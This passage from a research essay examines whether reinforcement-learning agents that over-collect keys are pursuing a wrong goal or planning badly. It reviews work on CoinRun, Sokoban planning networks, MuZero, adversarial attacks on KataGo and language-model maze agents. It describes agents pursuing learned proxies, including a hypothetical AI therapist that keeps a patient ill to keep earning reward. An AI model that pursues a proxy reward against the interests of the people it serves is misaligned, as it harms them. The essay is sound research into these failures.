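The switch comes at β of about 0.126. Below that, the mixture does not harm a perfect optimizer. Just above it, the agent's true average falls from 1.12 to −1. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the terminal goal becomes more rewarding and harder to revisit. It is about 1.1 per cent when M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100. For this example, Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, makes the optimizer behave as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof covers any ε below β/3 and any M above 9/β².

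They analyse only perfect optimizers, but we can give the same mixtures to planners with limited lookahead. Suppose a planner adds up the rewards of the next few states without discounting, acts, and then plans again. With β = 0.15, a depth-1 planner at the instrumental goal compares 1.66 for staying with 19.83 for moving on. It moves on, and so achieves the best possible true average. A depth-2 planner can stay for one step and still reach the terminal goal on the next, for a total of about 21.5, whereas leaving at once gives 19.83 followed by 0. It stays, faces the same choice again, and so never reaches the terminal goal. The same happens at every greater depth.

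With β = 0.10, the agent moves on at planning depth 1, but at depths 2 to 5 it keeps putting off leaving and never goes. From depth 6, it plans far enough into the next lap to move on again. Whether better planning helps can therefore depend on both the size of the mixture and the range of depths tested.

Mixtures like this can arise when people teach a system what to value. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may only want to be healthy. Common methods for learning a reward function from such choices assume that people compare immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider the expected future, and the method compares single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data it learns the value function, up to a constant. This is full conflation (β = 1). At ε = 1/15, any M above about 1.08 then produces the worst outcome.

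They connect this with an agent that other researchers had trained on the arcade game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because the learned function gave it reward for getting that far. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time, because a cured patient would stop coming and the therapist would get no more reward.

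These cases are so severe because the agent can seldom return to the goal but can return to the means without limit. The maze meets the first condition, since a chest opens only once. It mostly fails the second, because a key disappears when the agent picks it up, so ten keys can waste only a limited part of an episode. The closest match is the 2022 agent's pursuit of the pictures in its inventory, which never disappeared.

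### Does the agent have a goal of this kind?

In the three-state example, the optimizer is given a faulty reward function, whereas the keys agent's reward function was correct. The result therefore supports the terminal-goal reading only if training gave the agent a goal that combines keys and chests, and the agent chooses its actions to pursue that goal. If training gave it only a habit of approaching keys, adding search will not necessarily make it better at collecting them, because search needs a goal.

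A more basic objection is that goals may not divide neatly into means and ends. The genes for chlorophyll in plants hardly ever change, and someone could predict fairly well how a plant's other genes evolve by assuming that they exist to pass on the chlorophyll genes. But the chlorophyll genes persist because they came early and so many others now depend on them that replacing them would break too much, not because evolution favours chlorophyll for its own sake. An agent's goals could develop similarly, with an early goal leading to a strategy that becomes hard to change and then leads to further strategies. In that case it would be more useful to ask which goals can displace which others than to ask which are terminal. Singh and colleagues also think the difference between means and ends is one of degree, since even eating and sex only predict evolutionary success.

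The reply is that means depend on beliefs in a way that ends do not, as Yudkowsky's example of the trip for chocolate illustrates. Strategies also don't always turn into goals, since many people work for years at jobs they never come to love. We can therefore test whether the keys agent collects fewer keys when it can work out that another key will open nothing.

Better planning could correct the agent somewhat. With a mixed goal that puts 3 per cent of its weight on keys, a spare key is worth a detour of about ten steps while three chests remain unopened. A better planner with that goal would skip spare keys that need a longer detour and collect the others more efficiently. Its over-collection could fall in a maze where spare keys are far apart and rise in one where they are close together.

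## What stronger planning means in an agent with no separate planner

Both predictions assume that the agent compares courses of action and picks the best one by some standard, whether that is chests or keys. But training could have left it with only a habit of stepping towards a key when one is on the screen. Such an agent has no plans to improve and no goal for better plans to serve, so neither prediction follows until someone says how they would add planning.

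Vlad Mikulik raised this doubt in a reply to Barnett's 2019 proposal for the game. He welcomed the idea but was unsure that key-collecting would be enough to reveal a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, "if the agent has too simple a policy".

### A habit of moving towards keys

The best evidence for the habit view comes from CoinRun, where the critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall permeable. A policy that pursued what the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time.

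Although training had used the critic's estimates to shape this policy, the policy and critic still favoured different things. Langosco and colleagues call what the policy learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch could misdirect a policy even if its critic had learned the true values.

If the keys agent is similar, it may have no single goal, because its policy and its critic might favor different ones. The CoinRun result doesn't show that the policy was only a habit, because in a platform game a habit of running right looks the same as pursuing the objective "move right", which is how Langosco and colleagues describe it. The far side of the wall was also unfamiliar to the critic, so its lower estimates there may reflect errors more than a preference for walls. Nobody has reported the same comparison of policy and critic for keys and chests.

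Another of the 2022 experiments shows how an apparent preference can come from a detail of perception. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze to find out why.

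The network receives the screen as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed used in training. Most seem to have learned to detect the goal mainly through one colour grid, and which one was arbitrary. Differences in how strongly agents preferred green lines to red ones explained 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so other factors also affected those choices.

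The keys agent's trips to its inventory display may have a similar cause. A picture of a key would activate whatever the network uses to detect keys, even when there was no key to collect.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the 2022 agents, which had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that compared routes should respond to the number of steps, since a straight line may pass through walls. This agent also responded to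 straight-line distance, as it would if it were acting partly from habit.

But the same network contained something more like a goal. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network tracked where the cheese was. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, they could often send the agent to a different part of the maze. So the network stored a target location, and other parts of the network steered the agent towards it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent had several goals and that the context determined which one it pursued. If the keys agent works like this, a nearby key may trigger the pursuit of keys, and looking further ahead would not change that unless it also changed what triggers the pursuit.

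### Planning in networks trained without search

But an agent can plan without a separate planner. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no search program and no built-in model of the rules. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move.

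Bush and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to predict for each square on the board whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

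To check that the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, one for testing the agent's own route and one for the route of a box. Each level had a short solution and a long one, and they edited the network's activity to represent the long one. The agent took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, when they edited its own route, and in 56 to 81 per cent when they edited the route of a box. Random edits of similar size worked in about a third of cases at most.

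A plan of this kind need not come from comparing alternatives. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. In a similar network, they found a plan that predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, though they had low confidence in this result.

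In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network therefore does compare alternatives, but in pieces at individual squares, which may be why the earlier search found no value attached to each whole plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real mesa-optimizer.

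The habit view therefore can't rest on the absence of a planning part. It needs evidence about what the keys agent's network computes, and none of these studies examined that agent. There are reasons to doubt that it plans as the Sokoban agents do:

- It has no memory. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a feedforward Sokoban network, but that network had about three times as many convolutional layers as the 15 that Mini and colleagues counted in the 2022 maze agent.
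- Its training gave it less reason to plan. Sokoban punishes short-sighted moves severely, while an agent in the few-keys levels could take every key and open chests in almost any order at little cost.

Bush and colleagues also tried their method on a small version of Pac-Man, which is closer to keys and chests because the agent moves around a maze collecting things. The agent often seemed to plan a path to one target, such as a pill, with no fixed planning horizon. They found little sign that it planned a route for the rest of the episode. These results are also preliminary, but they suggest a possibility that neither reading covers: the keys agent might plan how to reach the next key without ever considering whether it needs one. Better planning would then help it collect keys faster by shortening its routes, even if keys were not its terminal goal.

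A network can also plan well and then not follow the plan. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the chess network Leela Chess Zero, which normally works with a search program but plays strongly without one. They read out the move that the network favoured at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favoured the right move at a middle layer but chose a different one at the end. Its look-ahead worked normally in these positions. The solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the later layers shifted towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this shift, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

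If the keys agent had a planner and a key-collecting habit arranged like this, a better planner would make no difference, because the agent would still collect the fourth key even if its planner determined that the key was useless.

### Five ways to strengthen planning

An experimenter could attach a search program that knows the rules of the maze and scores each plan by the chest reward. A deep enough search would nearly eliminate over-collection, whether the agent had pursued chests, pursued keys or merely followed a habit. This is because the program would now choose the moves, using a goal supplied by the experimenter.

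The choice of score determines which plan the search picks. Suppose the search covers the whole one-chest corridor from the planning-error section, and the episode continues after the chest opens. The search scores plans by the mixed goal of keys and chests that Abdel Sadek and colleagues define. If keys carry less than about 23 per cent of the weight in the score, the best plan opens the chest first. If they carry more, the best plan collects all three spare keys first. The search is equally good in both cases, so an experimenter who writes the score by hand determines the result in advance.

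Scoring the search with the agent's own critic avoids this problem, at least in part, because the critic's estimates come from training. The chess results suggest that a critic can correct a policy. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles where Leela's policy lost the right move, its value head, which plays the role of the critic, rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy's choice. A search one move deep would therefore have favoured the right move. Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because the policy had failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often the critic is better in general. In CoinRun, the critic would instead have sent the agent back to the wall. Either way, the experiment would show what the critic rates highly, but it was the policy that went after the keys.

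Searching with a critic also raises a technical problem, because a critic estimates only the reward still to come. Once the agent opens a chest, the estimate no longer includes that chest's reward. In the one-chest corridor, a perfect critic would assign 0.9 to standing beside the chest with a key and 0 to having opened it, so a search that used only the critic's final estimate would stop beside the chest without opening it. Chess does not have this problem because the result comes only at the end of the game.

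In keys and chests, the search must therefore also count the rewards along each path. If the experimenter supplies the chest reward, a deeper search depends more on the experimenter's goal and less on the critic. Deeper search could then reduce over-collection even if the critic greatly overrated keys.

One way to strengthen planning is to give the agent more computation before each move. An experimenter can do this with a recurrent agent by holding it still while its network keeps running on the same screen. Bush and colleagues did this for five steps, which gave their Sokoban network 15 extra runs through its layers. The routes that their probes read from the network became steadily more accurate, and the agent solved more levels. The network's weights stay the same throughout, so the experimenter adds no new goal or training.

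If a keys agent collected fewer spare keys after extra computation, that would support the planning-error reading. If it collected them faster, that would support either the terminal-goal reading or the possibility that it plans only its route to the next key. If its behaviour didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be acting only from habit, or the extra computation might have failed to improve its plans. We could distinguish these two explanations only by examining the inside of the network.

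This test wouldn't work on the 2022 agent because it has no memory, so it would compute the same output from the same screen however often it ran. Someone would first have to train a recurrent agent on levels with few keys and check that it over-collects. Even then, extra time only lets a network continue computations it has already learned. The few-keys levels never required the agent to compare its keys with the remaining chests, so it may not have learned to.

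Training a larger network on the same levels could give it the capacity to plan further ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that has k layers and searches a graph with a look-ahead of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. Five layers give 5 steps and eight layers give 33. The paper also proves that training can produce such a network, but from carefully chosen examples that show the steps of a search. The keys agent was trained only with a reward for opening chests, so a larger version would not necessarily use its extra layers to plan.

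A larger network is also a different agent, and it may have acquired a different goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed which object their agents preferred just by changing the random seed. If the larger network collected fewer spare keys, it might be planning better or it might be pursuing a different goal. Training many networks of each size would average out differences between seeds, but it would not separate these two explanations if larger networks tend to acquire different goals from smaller ones.

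**Retraining with search.** Leela's developers use search during training as well as in play. A search program guided by the network chooses the moves in practice games. Training then adjusts the policy to match how often the search explored each move, and the value head to predict the results of the games.

A keys agent trained this way would learn from moves that a search had selected. If that search used the chest reward, every move the agent learned from would reflect the designers' goal. On levels with spare keys, the agent would also learn directly that the extra keys bring no reward. It might well stop over-collecting, but an experimenter could not tell whether its planning had improved or its goal had changed.

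This kind of training also doesn't reliably remove a habit. Leela was trained this way, and according to Sandmann and colleagues, the training target would have put almost all the weight on the right move in the puzzles its policy got wrong.

### Keeping the score fixed

A fair test must make the planner stronger without changing whatever scores the plans. This is straightforward in principle for an agent with a separate planner. The experimenter trains the agent once, freezes everything it has learned, including the reward it assigns along the way and its end-of-search estimate, and changes only the lookahead depth. For an agent that plans inside one network, extra computation is the only one of the five methods that comes close to this.

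Even frozen weights may not be enough, because a learned planner can combine scoring and search. In Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so a shorter solution is worth more. But Taufeeque and colleagues found in a 2025 study that the activity representing a route does not encode the route's length. The network tends to choose the shorter of two routes because routes grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one usually connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route. The agent's preference for short routes came from how the search ran rather than from a separate score.

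They also strengthened this planner directly. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. A similar change to a keys agent might extend its plans, but it might also accidentally change the agent's priorities by altering how often it chooses a route to a nearby key over one to a distant chest. The experimenter could check for this by testing whether the agent still makes the same choices between keys and chests on simple levels that the weaker planner already handled well.

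An agent with only a habit cannot meet the condition, because nothing in it scores plans. An experimenter who added a planner would also have to supply the planner's goal, and whether the agent then collected more keys or fewer would depend on that goal.

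## What trained agents did with more search or thinking time

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether more search or thinking time changes how a trained agent plays the keys-and-chests game. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. varied the levels but did not give a trained agent more search or thinking time. The evidence on planning comes from other games and tasks, so it is all indirect.

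Abdel Sadek and colleagues used their exhaustive program, a perfect planner, to choose training levels rather than moves. One of their training methods keeps a pool of levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and edits those levels slightly to make more. When the exhaustive program supplied the best possible score, agents trained this way generalized well at every nonzero share of many-keys levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When the method instead used the highest score the agent had reached on a level, it did worse than ordinary training, because an agent rarely scores well by luck in a maze with few chests. The perfect planner helped by giving the agent more practice with spare keys, not by making it a better planner.

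### Longer training episodes in Monster Gridworld

One result from Shah and colleagues superficially resembles a case where looking further ahead cured over-collection. In their game, Monster Gridworld, the agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If the agent has a shield when it is caught, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can hold ten shields, but five monsters can use up only five. Once the monsters are gone, shields are useless.

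Shah and colleagues trained ten agents at each of three episode lengths: 25, 100 and 200 steps. They discarded the best and worst of each ten and ran the rest for 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25 steps collected useless shields at the expense of apples, and training on 100 steps was enough to stop this. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically, and on a board without monsters they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. In the videos Shah and colleagues chose as illustrations, the 100-step agent switches almost entirely to apples.

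But longer training episodes change what an agent learns from, not how far it looks ahead when it acts. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so the 25-step agents had very little experience of a board without them. After that, trained agents often destroy all the monsters, so the 100-step agents could spend much of their training on boards where only apples mattered. Trial and error there could teach them to ignore shields without any planning.

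The longer episodes also let the agents learn from rewards further in the future, which makes the result harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues could have separated the two changes by starting some 25-step episodes with no monsters, but they do not report doing this.

The 25-step agents did not chase shields at every opportunity, either. Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. An outdated estimate of what shields are worth, a mixed goal or a habit could each explain this partial over-collection, so the experiment doesn't support one reading over the other.

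More varied training also corrected the CoinRun agent. When Shah and colleagues repeated that experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. Training for much longer on an unchanged mix of levels helped far less. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a game where a mouse has to go to a piece of cheese rather than a dish, the agents became only slightly more robust.

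### MuZero with a larger search budget

A more direct test of planning is to train a program once and then let it search more. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports this test on MuZero, a program that learns a policy, a value function and a model of how a game works. MuZero combines these in a tree search. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new situation, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update the scores of the moves that led there.

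Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero with different amounts of search. On the games used in training, it scored 7.4 percentage points higher with its normal amount of search than with none. The normal amount was between 10 and 50 simulations per move in most games. Raising this to 625 lowered the median score to 4.7 points below the normal result. When they replaced the learned model with the true rules of the game, extra search raised the median by only about 2 points. The study is old for a fast-moving field, but few later studies vary search so systematically.

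Their test on unfamiliar mazes is closer to keys and chests. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of a different type. With the learned model, extra search improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations, then lowered them badly. With the game's true rules, search helped somewhat more, and scores began to decline only at 3,125 simulations. Even the best of these scores was well below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

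The decline with the true rules must have come from the policy or the value function, the only learned parts of the search. A second test points to the value function. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries every move at each step instead of concentrating on promising ones, performance collapsed with any amount of search, even under the true rules. They suggest this happened because breadth-first search tries moves the policy seldom makes, for which value estimates are least reliable.

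A keys agent might have the same weakness. It had little reason to walk past a key in the few-keys levels, so its critic would have had few examples of what happens when it does. More search would compare that option with the others more often, but it would still rely on an estimate based on those few examples.

These results show that a planner with the right reward can get worse with more search, a possibility that the simplest version of the planning-error prediction leaves out. They don't favour the view that MuZero had learned a wrong goal.

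### Newer results on search with learned values

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that adding search can hurt an agent's performance. They gave MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without search, a planner that samples sequences of three actions and scores each by its predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of later rewards. The normalized score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on one standard set of simulated robots and from 0.84 to 0.65 on another, though it rose slightly on humanoid robots with hands. MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, an agent that usually benefits from the same search, so poor predictions of what each action would do don't explain the difference.

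Chang and colleagues trace the damage to overestimated values. The search chose actions that the policy would not have chosen, but the agent learned its values from the actions the policy would take next. It therefore had little data on the actions the search chose, and its estimates of their value were too high. To counter this, the team trained ten value functions instead of two and always used the lowest estimate. With this and a few smaller changes, the score on the first set of robots rose to 1.54. Part of the benefit came from using the lowest estimate during planning, because the score dropped by 0.33 when the team scored plans with the average of the ten and kept the lowest only for training.

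These experiments do not isolate the effect of adding search to an agent that is already trained, because the search also gathered the training data. Taking the lowest of ten value estimates also might not work on spare keys. It helps when the estimates disagree, but if all ten value functions learned from levels where each key could open a chest, they could all make the same mistake about the fourth key.

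The same paper shows that search can fail even with perfect predictions and perfect values. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each step, and only one keeps a distant reward within reach. If the planner samples 1,000 random plans, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding a good one when it looks 3 steps ahead, but only about a 1 in 10 million chance when it looks 10 steps ahead.

A maze has the same problem. If a chest lies ten steps down a straight corridor and the agent can move in four directions, only one of the 1,048,576 possible ten-step plans reaches it. A planner that tried 1,000 random plans would find the chest in about one search in 1,000, but would almost always find a key two steps away. Planning further ahead could then make over-collection worse in an agent whose only goal was chests, unless something guided the planner towards good plans.

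Several other studies from 2026 kept the learned score fixed and varied the search, or kept the search and varied the score:

- *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a wider search raised success with the same learned score, even though that score often passed over a plan that would have worked. When a robot had to push an object into place, one search over 9,000 action sequences succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.1 per cent for repeated small searches totalling 1,920 sequences. In a maze, the repeated small searches did better, at 89.6 per cent against 77.1.
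- *V-VLAPS* (2026) compares two planners for robot tasks, one of which also uses a learned value. Both succeeded 87.4 per cent of the time with ten minutes of search. With thirty minutes, the planner with the learned value reached 91.6 per cent and the other 88.4.
- *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a planner for a simulated robot in a maze that improves its plan in up to 90 small steps. The extra steps could keep lowering the predicted distance to the goal without bringing the robot any closer to it.
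- *pico-WAM* (2026) reports that the plans its search selected promised 10.9 pixels of progress on average and delivered 1.2. Exact scoring improved control even when the learned system still proposed the plans, so the score was at least partly to blame.

We would expect the last two results if a search for high scores finds plans whose scores are too high. Learned scores don't always lead to this. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, the program that picks teams for battle games lost nothing to errors in its values when the simulated world came from the same class of network as the program's own, because its values suited that world. The keys agent's training did not ensure that its values would suit levels with spare keys.

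The *pico-WAM* planner's main score also rose, from 43.8 to 78.4 per cent with the same kind of search, when its training included the results of actions not taken in the demonstrations. As in Monster Gridworld, much of the improvement came from experience of the neglected alternatives.

### Search during training

Search may help an agent more during training than during testing. Hamrick and colleagues removed search from different stages of MuZero and measured how much of its full performance remained. An agent that searched throughout training but not in the final test kept 90.3 per cent. One with almost no search at any stage kept 46.7 per cent.

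*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) describes a program that searches for solutions to training puzzles and uses what it finds to improve its learned values, which guide its next searches. After training on block-stacking problems with fewer than 30 blocks, it solved problems with 488 blocks without any search. However, it never learned to solve all the training problems in a floor-tiling domain.

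When a search reaches the goal, each step on the path gets a score that the program has achieved, and training never sets the target for that step below this score. This corrects values that are too low, but the value of a spare key would be too high. Only the ordinary updates could lower it, and only if the training problems included spare keys. Aichmüller and colleagues did not study wrong goals.

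### Attacks on a Go program

The Go program KataGo gives the best-documented case of an error that persists despite enormous amounts of search. KataGo uses a tree search guided by a neural network, and it gets stronger with more visits, the positions it examines before each move. It is almost certainly trying to win, so its mistakes are fairly pure planning errors.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo. The most effective one lures KataGo into losing a large ring of connected stones, a tactic players call a cyclic attack. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers could still beat it. The web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes another variant, in which the attacker stalls by passing during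 the opening.

| Attack | KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, 2022 | Patched against an earlier trick | No search | 100% |
| Cyclic, 2022 | Patched against an earlier trick | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic, 2022 | Unpatched | 10 million | 72% |
| Cyclic, later version | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic, later version | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Stalling | Trained against earlier attacks | 512 | 91.5% |
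| Stalling | Trained against earlier attacks | 4,096 | 5% |

More search by KataGo generally lowered the attackers' win rates, but by very different amounts. Only rows with the same attack and the same version make a fair comparison. Eight times as much search almost eliminated the stalling attack's wins. Against the 2022 cyclic attack, going from no search to 4,096 visits made hardly any difference, although KataGo with 4,096 visits was much stronger than the best human players.

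In an online discussion, *Beyond the board*, one commenter guesses why. The attacks may delay the disaster by so many moves that the network doesn't detect it, and the network may rate the critical moves so low that the search hardly examines them. The short-sighted planner in the one-chest corridor similarly showed no improvement until its lookahead passed a certain depth. In a real program, that depth may vary greatly between mistakes.

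These Go results are dated, and later versions of KataGo may do better. But losing its stones was not KataGo's goal, so a real program's failure to improve with more search doesn't prove that its goal is wrong either.

### Extra thinking steps in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues provide the clearest example of extra thinking correcting a short-sighted choice. They built Sokoban levels with a box that the agent could push straight onto a target. That push would block a corridor the agent still needed to enter, so it had to push the box out of the way instead. An agent that considered only the immediate gain would always push the box onto the target.

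The trained network often needed extra thinking steps to avoid this mistake, and more of them when the corridor was longer. We would expect this if the network had to extend its plan far enough to discover the blockage.

This result supports the planning-error prediction better than any other in these experiments. Like picking up a spare key, the easy push looks like progress but interferes with the rest of the task. But training on Sokoban, unlike training on the few-keys levels, strongly rewarded checking for such mistakes.

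### Planners that pursue impossible targets

Some planners invent a situation to aim for and then work out how to reach it. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identifies a common failure in these agents. They sometimes generate targets they cannot reach, and most of these agents accept and pursue them anyway. Zhao distinguishes targets that are permanently unreachable from those that are only temporarily so.

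Zhao's remedy is to have the agent learn to estimate whether it can reach each target and reject the ones it can't, since searching longer for a route to an impossible target would only waste time. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agent, both those that plan just before acting and those that use planning to improve what they have learned.

The keys agent's pursuit of the pictures in its inventory display looks a lot like this failure. The agent can never reach a picture of a key, so a good feasibility check would reject it as a target. A closed chest would be only temporarily out of reach for an agent with no keys.

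A spare key, however, is a feasible target. The agent can walk to it and pick it up, so the check would approve the trip. Rejecting it would again require an agent that cares about chests. Zhao's result therefore offers a way to stop the agent from chasing pictures, but not from collecting spare keys. An agent that changed in this way would fit either reading.

### Language models with useless keys

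*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in small mazes drawn as text. The model sees the whole maze, reasons in writing, and chooses one move at a time. In one version, it needs a key to open a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs of this version.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key. A wrong move may bring the model closer to the key only because of where the key lies, so that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison.

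In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no preference should do so in about half. This suggests some attraction to keys, but it isn't over-collection as defined here, because picking up the key added no time. The success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key in the maze and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

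The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in its instructions. That would make the key attractive without making it a terminal goal. The attraction could equally come from a mistaken belief that the key might be useful. The experiment did not vary how long the model reasoned, so we can't tell whether more thought would have weakened or strengthened the attraction.

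In the study, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity predicted its next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, predictions were more accurate before reasoning, though still below 8 per cent. The accuracy of a maze map read from the activity also fell after reasoning, from about 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning seems to have settled the next move more than it extended the plan, so a longer chain of thought is not necessarily a deeper search.

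Many of the model's mistakes in the ordinary mazes were consistent with its apparent internal map of the maze. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze that the researchers decoded from the model's activity. This figure is rough because the decoded maps were blurry. When a model's map is wrong, planning more carefully with that map will not help much.

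A much older language model, Gopher, made a similar error with questions instead of keys. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables as a means to working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning directly, on tasks that did not involve keys. They built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. When simple counting questions contained irrelevant details, Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by them as their reasoning grew longer. On a prediction task, longer reasoning shifted models from sensible assumptions to features that only seemed to matter. The researchers chose tasks to bring out this effect, and the models are now more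 than a year old, but the result shows that extra reasoning can make a model give more weight to something useless.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models fail in a consistent direction. It split errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which differs between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

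A model with a firm terminal goal of collecting keys should make much the same mistake every time, and make it more effectively when it thinks longer. The finding is evidence against this for the tasks measured, but not strong evidence, because variance can make up a larger share of the error when total error is smaller, and models may reason longer on the questions they find hardest.

### When extra planning corrects an error

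Where extra planning worked, the agent considered the better option, and following it a little further made it look better. In Sokoban, the network had to plan as far as the blocked corridor. KataGo needed several thousand visits against the stalling attack. The learned score had to rank the plans roughly correctly by the time the search stopped, but it did not have to be accurate everywhere, as the robot that pushed an object into place shows.

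Extra planning failed or did harm when the search never tried the better option, when the consequences were too far ahead for it to reach, or when it reached situations where the learned values were too high. MuZero in unfamiliar mazes is the most worrying example for the view that over-pursuit is a planning error. Its goal was right, and in one version its rules were too, but its performance got worse beyond a certain amount of search. A level with many keys would also be unfamiliar to a keys agent that pursues chests, so moderate extra search might leave its over-collection unchanged or even increase it.

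In the keys and chests task, it would therefore be more informative if the agent over-collected less when it searched further with its own learned values than if it over-collected more or the same amount. Either of the latter results could mean that the agent treats keys as a terminal goal, but there are other explanations, and most of them have already occurred in agents that were pursuing the right goal.

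Additional relevant experience corrected errors more reliably than additional search did. It worked in Monster Gridworld and CoinRun, and Hamrick and colleagues judged that training on the new mazes would have helped MuZero far more than any amount of search in them. But correcting an agent this way would not show whether it had started with a bad estimate, a wrong goal or a habit.

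## How to test which reading is right

An agent's behavior depends on both what it pursues and how well it plans, but an observer sees only the behavior. If an agent walks past a chest to fetch a fourth key, its goal or its planning could be at fault.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation doesn't solve this problem. They studied how to infer what people want from what they do, but the argument applies to any agent.

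A planner can be modelled as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) equals the agent's policy π. In this model, the observer already knows π completely, and so knows what the agent would do in every situation.

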